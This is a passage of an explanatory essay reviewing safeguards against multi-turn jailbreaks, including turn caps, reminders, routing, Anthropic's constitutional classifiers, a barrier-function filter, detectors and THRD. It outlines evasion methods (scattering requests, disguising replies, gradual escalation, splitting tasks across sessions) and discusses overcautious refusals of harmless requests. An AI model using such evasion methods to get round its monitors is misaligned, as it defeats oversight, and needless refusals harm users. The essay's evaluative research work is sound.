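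Outsiders can't test the formula directly on commercial chatbots because they can't read the activations, as Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* points out. For these systems, Johnson and Huo mostly match features of published reports, such as harm that increases as a conversation escalates, to terms in the formula. Many other theories would fit those features equally well. The formula also does worse when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a negative, since "the Earth is not flat" has nearly the same vector as "the Earth is flat".

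Johnson and Huo's most useful evidence about long conversations doesn't depend on the formula. Stanford researchers had collected and labelled the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from these logs to see what predicted a bad reply.

| Predictor of a bad reply | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was bad | 4.7 | 3.5–6.4 |
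| User's previous message was bad | 2.7 | 1.7–4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so length made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for content. This result, from real conversations with people in distress, is evidence against the idea that safeguards weaken just because a conversation is long.

The order of the three ratios means little, although Johnson and Huo claim that only a theory like theirs predicts it. An odds ratio depends on the unit of its predictor, and a share, a yes-or-no label and a length have no common unit. Johnson and Huo also acknowledge that they analysed labels on the messages and not the models' activations, so the analysis doesn't test the vectors in the formula. Any process in which one bad reply makes the next one more likely would give a similar result, including the mixture that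 Wolf and colleagues describe. The result would also be similar if some people wrote about delusions throughout their conversations and others never did.

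## Safeguards that act during the conversation

In the chat logs that Johnson and Huo analysed, a bad reply was more likely when more of the earlier conversation had been bad. Stepping in at the first bad reply might therefore prevent several others. Conversation-level safeguards can do this because they consider several turns and act during the conversation. The rule they apply may be as fixed as a system prompt. For example, a five-round limit never changes, but it takes effect only when the conversation reaches that length.

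Safeguards that act during the conversation include repeating the system prompt and activation capping, which keeps a model's activations near those of its usual assistant character. Other safeguards work from outside the model by ending a conversation early, passing it to a different model or blocking a message.

### Caps, reminders and handovers

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine, Bing, to early testers. Some of them got hostile or lovesick replies in long conversations. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited users to five rounds per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth round, the user had to start again with an empty context.

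The per-conversation limit restricts how much history can build up, and the daily limit restricts how many attempts a user gets. Both are easy to apply because nobody has to judge any content, but they stop harmless conversations as well as harmful ones. Users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six rounds per conversation and 60 per day, with further increases later. Five rounds is also enough for considerable steering, since the average jailbreak by Scale AI's human testers was only slightly longer.

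In its published system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic writes that the model may forget its instructions over a long conversation, and that Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of the user's message. In 2025, users reported that the reminder included instructions to avoid flattery and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Some complained that Claude turned cold halfway through a project or started questioning their mental health. These complaints don't show how often this happened, but a reminder triggered by length will reach everyone who has a long conversation, and most of them aren't experiencing mania or psychosis.

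In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to its reasoning models, saying that those models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected that ChatGPT was switching models without notice, sometimes over messages that were emotional but harmless. OpenAI replied that the switch applies to single messages and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. Routing can only help if the router detects sensitive conversations, which OpenAI says is hard.

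Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a conversation in Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic introduced this feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It intends the feature as a last resort against persistent abuse, and has told Claude not to use it when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the feature won't hold back a determined attacker for long.

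The announcements of these measures gave no failure rates from before and after the change. The figures for classifiers are much better.

### Classifiers that read both sides

A classifier is a separate program that labels text, here as acceptable or harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers start with a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not write about, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (not allowed). Claude then writes many acceptable and harmful prompts and replies, and the developers translate some and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on this material to judge the user's prompt and the other to judge the model's reply.

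Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

People did better than the machine-written prompts. In a public test in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

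One weakness of this design was that each classifier checked only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a request through a longer text so that no part looked harmful, or get the model to disguise its answer. A disguised answer can look harmless when read without the question.

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the reply in small batches as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation, so it can stop a reply partway through. But it used a larger model to check the replies and took about 50% more compute to run than the pair.

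The next two versions needed less compute. In the first, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit. With one exchange in ten passed on, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The small classifier can flag exchanges liberally, because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

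In the last version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations that the model produces anyway as it writes. Let ψ be the activations at one token, and let *w* and *b* be numbers learned in training. During training, the probe's score at token *t* is an average over the last *M* tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w\cdot\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

A function σ then turns the score into a probability of harm. Averaging keeps a single odd token from making a whole reply look harmful. If one token scores 8 and the nine before it each score −2, the average is −1, which gives a 27% probability of harm. The odd token alone would have given over 99.9%.

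United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that this probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. That stage combines the probe's output, weighted at 55%, with an external classifier's, weighted at 45%.

The table shows how the four systems did against paid testers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about these weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

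| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 19 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | Under 3 |

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but that claim is based on two vulnerabilities. If the new classifier had been no better than the old pair, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The last system also did better than the two before it, but that could just as easily be chance. The three systems that read both sides of the conversation had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries,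 less than half the old pair's rate. This is better evidence that context helps, although Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during testing.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. That is encouraging, but paid testers can miss such jailbreaks. They found none for the two-stage system either, yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

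The gains in cost and convenience are clearer. The last system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 it would have refused 0.05% of harmless requests. If that rate is per exchange and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 exchanges has a 2.5% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At a rate of 0.38%, the chance would be 17%. The errors probably fall mostly on people such as chemistry teachers, whose ordinary questions are more like the ones the system is meant to block.

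These classifiers cover only one narrow subject. They would not stop the bank's assistant from recommending an index fund, or flag a conversation in which a lonely user and a chatbot slowly talk each other into a delusion. A bank could write its own constitution and train a classifier on it, but it would also have to find its own testers.

### The neural barrier function

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) applies an idea from robot control. A robot has to brake before it reaches a wall, so its controller must keep it out of any position from which a crash is unavoidable. The equivalent for a dialogue is to keep it out of any state in which a plausible next message would produce a harmful reply.

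The first step is to represent the dialogue as a state. An off-the-shelf program turns each user message into a vector *u* of 768 numbers that captures its meaning. A small neural network *f* then updates the state *x*, another 768 numbers, after each round:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0$$

A second network learns to use the state and the message to predict the meaning of the model's reply, so the state has to retain whatever in the history affects replies.

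The second step is to learn which states are safe. GPT-4o scored the replies in several thousand attack conversations from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as unsafe. A predictor *h* learned to guess that score from the state and the next message alone, before any reply exists. Its output is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the likeliest safe score:

$$h(x_{k-1}, u_k) = p(5) - \max_{y \in \{1,2,3,4\}} p(y)$$

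The barrier function is the worst case over all plausible next messages, plus a margin η:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{u}\, h(x, u) + \eta$$

A state is in the safe region when φ is below zero. Hu, Robey and Liu prove that a dialogue never leaves this region if φ is always below zero and would also be below zero in the next state, whatever the user writes.

Nobody can search through every plausible message, so in practice the last step is to calculate *h* only for the message the user has sent, and block it if *h* + η is zero or more. Suppose the bank trains such a filter, and at turn 9 the predictor gives a 40% chance of an unsafe reply and 35% to the most likely safe score. Then *h* is 0.05 and the filter blocks the message. The same words at the start of a conversation might get 10% and 60%, so *h* would be −0.5 and the filter would let them through.

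The proof assumes that the predictor's guesses are correct and that the learned state accurately represents the dialogue, so it guarantees less than it seems to. The state also comes only from the user's messages, so this filter would miss the assistant's unrequested recommendation at turn 6 of the bank's conversation.

The tests used 200 harmful goals and three kinds of automated attack, with up to eight turns each. The table shows the success rate per goal, averaged over the three attacks. The other columns show scores on the MMLU general-knowledge exam and how often the model refused the harmless XSTest prompts.

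| Model and safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none added | 42.7% | 66.0 | 7.8% |
| Safety system prompt | 30.3% | 65.7 | 17.8% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 25.8% | 63.3 | 21.7% |
| Barrier function, η = 0 | 26.3% | 64.5 | 8.7% |
| Barrier function, η = 0.001 | 12.3% | 46.7 | 9.6% |
| Phi-4, none added | 37.2% | 78.5 | 8.7% |
| Safety system prompt | 41.5% | 78.7 | 5.2% |
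| Safety fine-tuning | 28.0% | 76.8 | 13.9% |
| Barrier function, η = 0 | 21.3% | 76.7 | 8.7% |
| Barrier function, η = 0.001 | 9.7% | 56.1 | 10.0% |

With no margin, the filter did about as well as fine-tuning on Llama and somewhat better on Phi-4, with fewer needless refusals on both. That is a respectable result for a 115-million-parameter program that doesn't change the chat model. The system prompt helped Llama but not Phi-4.

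The larger gains came with lower exam scores, which the refusal column doesn't show. A blocked question counts as a wrong answer, so the fall from 66.0 to 46.7 means that the filter blocked about three in ten of the questions Llama would have got right. Hu, Robey and Liu attribute this to general-knowledge questions that come without context and are unfamiliar to the filter. It's odd that a margin of a thousandth matters so much. Many harmless questions must score just below zero, possibly because training pushes scores below zero but no further.

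The filter was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 but also works on other models. Its stricter setting cut the average attack success rate from 34% to 10% on GPT-5 and from 39% to 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals of harmless prompts roughly doubled on both, to 12.2% and 7.4% respectively.

### Whether more history helps a detector

A longer history gives a detector more evidence but also more irrelevant text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the security company Zscaler, addresses this with a detector that processes the conversation in two stages. One network summarises each turn separately, and a second compares the summaries and can look back at particular words.

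They tested the detector on 14,038 conversations they had collected or generated, of which 42% were jailbreaks. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When they replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, the detector caught only 75.6%, so comparing the turns helped.

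A false-alarm rate of 2.8% would cause problems in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 conversations, the detector would catch 92 of the 100 attacks and flag about 2,800 harmless conversations. About 30 in 31 alarms would be false. A company could use these alarms to choose conversations for a closer check, but it couldn't reasonably end a conversation because of a single alarm.

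The detector isn't really built for very long conversations either, despite the paper's title. It keeps only the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, and half of the test conversations had eight turns or fewer. The main test also used whole conversations except for the last reply, so it doesn't show how early in a conversation the detector would raise an alarm.

Another kind of detector got worse when it was given more of the conversation history. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted a method designed for single prompts. The method places a word of agreement, such as "Sure", after the user's text and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. These changes tend to point in a similar direction for harmful requests, so the method scores a text by how closely the changes for that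 text match this direction.

The detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, with Scale AI's human-written jailbreaks as the attacks and real chats as the harmless conversations, the AUC was 0.81 when the detector scored each user message alone, 0.76 when it scored three at a time and 0.74 when it scored them all together. It fell because the harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring the full history did better than scoring single messages (0.59 against 0.56), but neither is much better than chance.

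The detector failed completely against 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually. Its AUC was 0.31 in windows of three messages, so it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chat. It reads only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content tends to appear first in the model's replies. The exchange classifier and the Zscaler detector also read the replies and were trained on examples made for the purpose, so this result doesn't apply to them.

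Sheta and colleagues also show how much a detector's score depends on the harmless conversations in the test. The AUC for windows of three was 0.98 when those conversations were 183 machine-written ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of them also flagged 91% of 2,000 real ones. The machine-written chats were shorter as well as tidier, which explains some of the difference, but a detector that flags so many harmless conversations would be unusable in deployment.

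### Adding up warnings

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, need no training data, because their system works by asking a language model questions. At each turn the model rates the new message from 1 to 5 for risk. It also judges whether the conversation as a whole shows harmful intent and, in some cases, whether its last reply might help someone do harm. The system combines these as

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)\Omega$$

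where *R* is the rating of the new message and Ω grows with the warnings from the previous turn. A total of up to 2 gets a normal reply, a total above 2 and up to 3.5 gets a cautious one, and anything higher gets a refusal. A message rated 3 would get a cautious reply by itself. If earlier warnings have brought Ω to 2, its total is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the system refuses. Totals that keep rising from turn to turn incur a further penalty.

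THRD reduced the success rates of two automated multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B from 73–100% of goals to 0.2–4.0%. When Ma, Xu and colleagues removed the part of THRD that judges the conversation as a whole, one attack's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. Shuffling the earlier turns made very little difference, so THRD seems to rely more on what those turns contain than on their order.

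These questions added about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama on a single consumer graphics card. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but few help desk customers would tolerate a delay close to this long.

Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by only 2.8 points on each model, to 12.4% and 18.8%. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of THRD's rule that once it refuses one message, it refuses everything else in the conversation. A nurse who asks five harmless questions about overdoses could have the second one refused, and then all the rest. Removing this rule raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. That protection might justify the lost sessions in a service that handles dangerous biology, but it's hard to see how it could in a general assistant. Ma, Xu and colleagues suggest that such systems may need a way to recover after a refusal.

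### When the alarm is false

Most alarms from detectors for rare events are false, so the deployer's response to an alarm matters a lot. Blocking is the crudest response. Anthropic's cascade runs a second check after a first alarm, which the user never notices, and THRD's middle band still gives the user a reply. Routing is similarly gentle, since a misjudged user still gets an answer, though not from the model they chose.

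Wrongly ending a conversation may harm a person in distress. Someone who has finally mentioned suicide to a chatbot and is then told the conversation is over loses the one place where they were talking about it. A safeguard that fails to act when it should could do even more harm. None of the tests of these classifiers and filters measured either harm, because their harmful conversations all came from people or programs trying to extract prohibited content.

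### Attackers who adapt to the check

The automated attacks used to test the barrier function and THRD were designed to defeat chat models and did not account for the extra check. Both teams acknowledge that attackers who know about the check may design better attacks. The low attack success rates therefore reflect how the two systems handle familiar attacks more than how long they would last. Anthropic's testers knew they faced classifiers and had weeks to work around them, so Anthropic's figures deserve more weight, even though the company produced them itself.

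Defenders reply that getting past a classifier can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two attacks that disguise requests and replies. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other, which makes these attacks much less useful to someone who wants correct instructions. The team points out that the gap between the two suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

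Checks that run beside a model usually have less computing power than the model itself, and the argument about bounded filters relies on this weakness. A probe partly avoids it by using the model's own computations. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. That may be true of Anthropic's own probe, but gradual escalation got past the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested, which also relies on internal signals. Nobody had designed those attacks to fool the detector.

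The best reply is that a deployer can update the classifier. During the public test in 2025, Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, and an automatic grader told participants how close they were to succeeding. In a live service, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, add the new attack to the training data and release an update without retraining Claude. If nobody updates a classifier, an attacker can search for a conversation that gets past it, just as they would with frozen weights. The protection a classifier provides therefore depends partly on how fast its maker notices new attacks.

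### Work split between conversations

Except for Microsoft's daily limit, the safeguards described here reset with each new conversation. According to *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), security researchers at Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that criminals were splitting malicious work across separate sessions so that no single request looked harmful.

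Even an accurate check on one conversation can't detect a harmful task split across several. Companies can monitor accounts as well as conversations, as Anthropic suggests for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, but people who split a task carefully may never trigger one. To connect the pieces, a company would have to keep and compare each customer's requests over weeks, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. Even then, someone could divide the task between two accounts or two companies.
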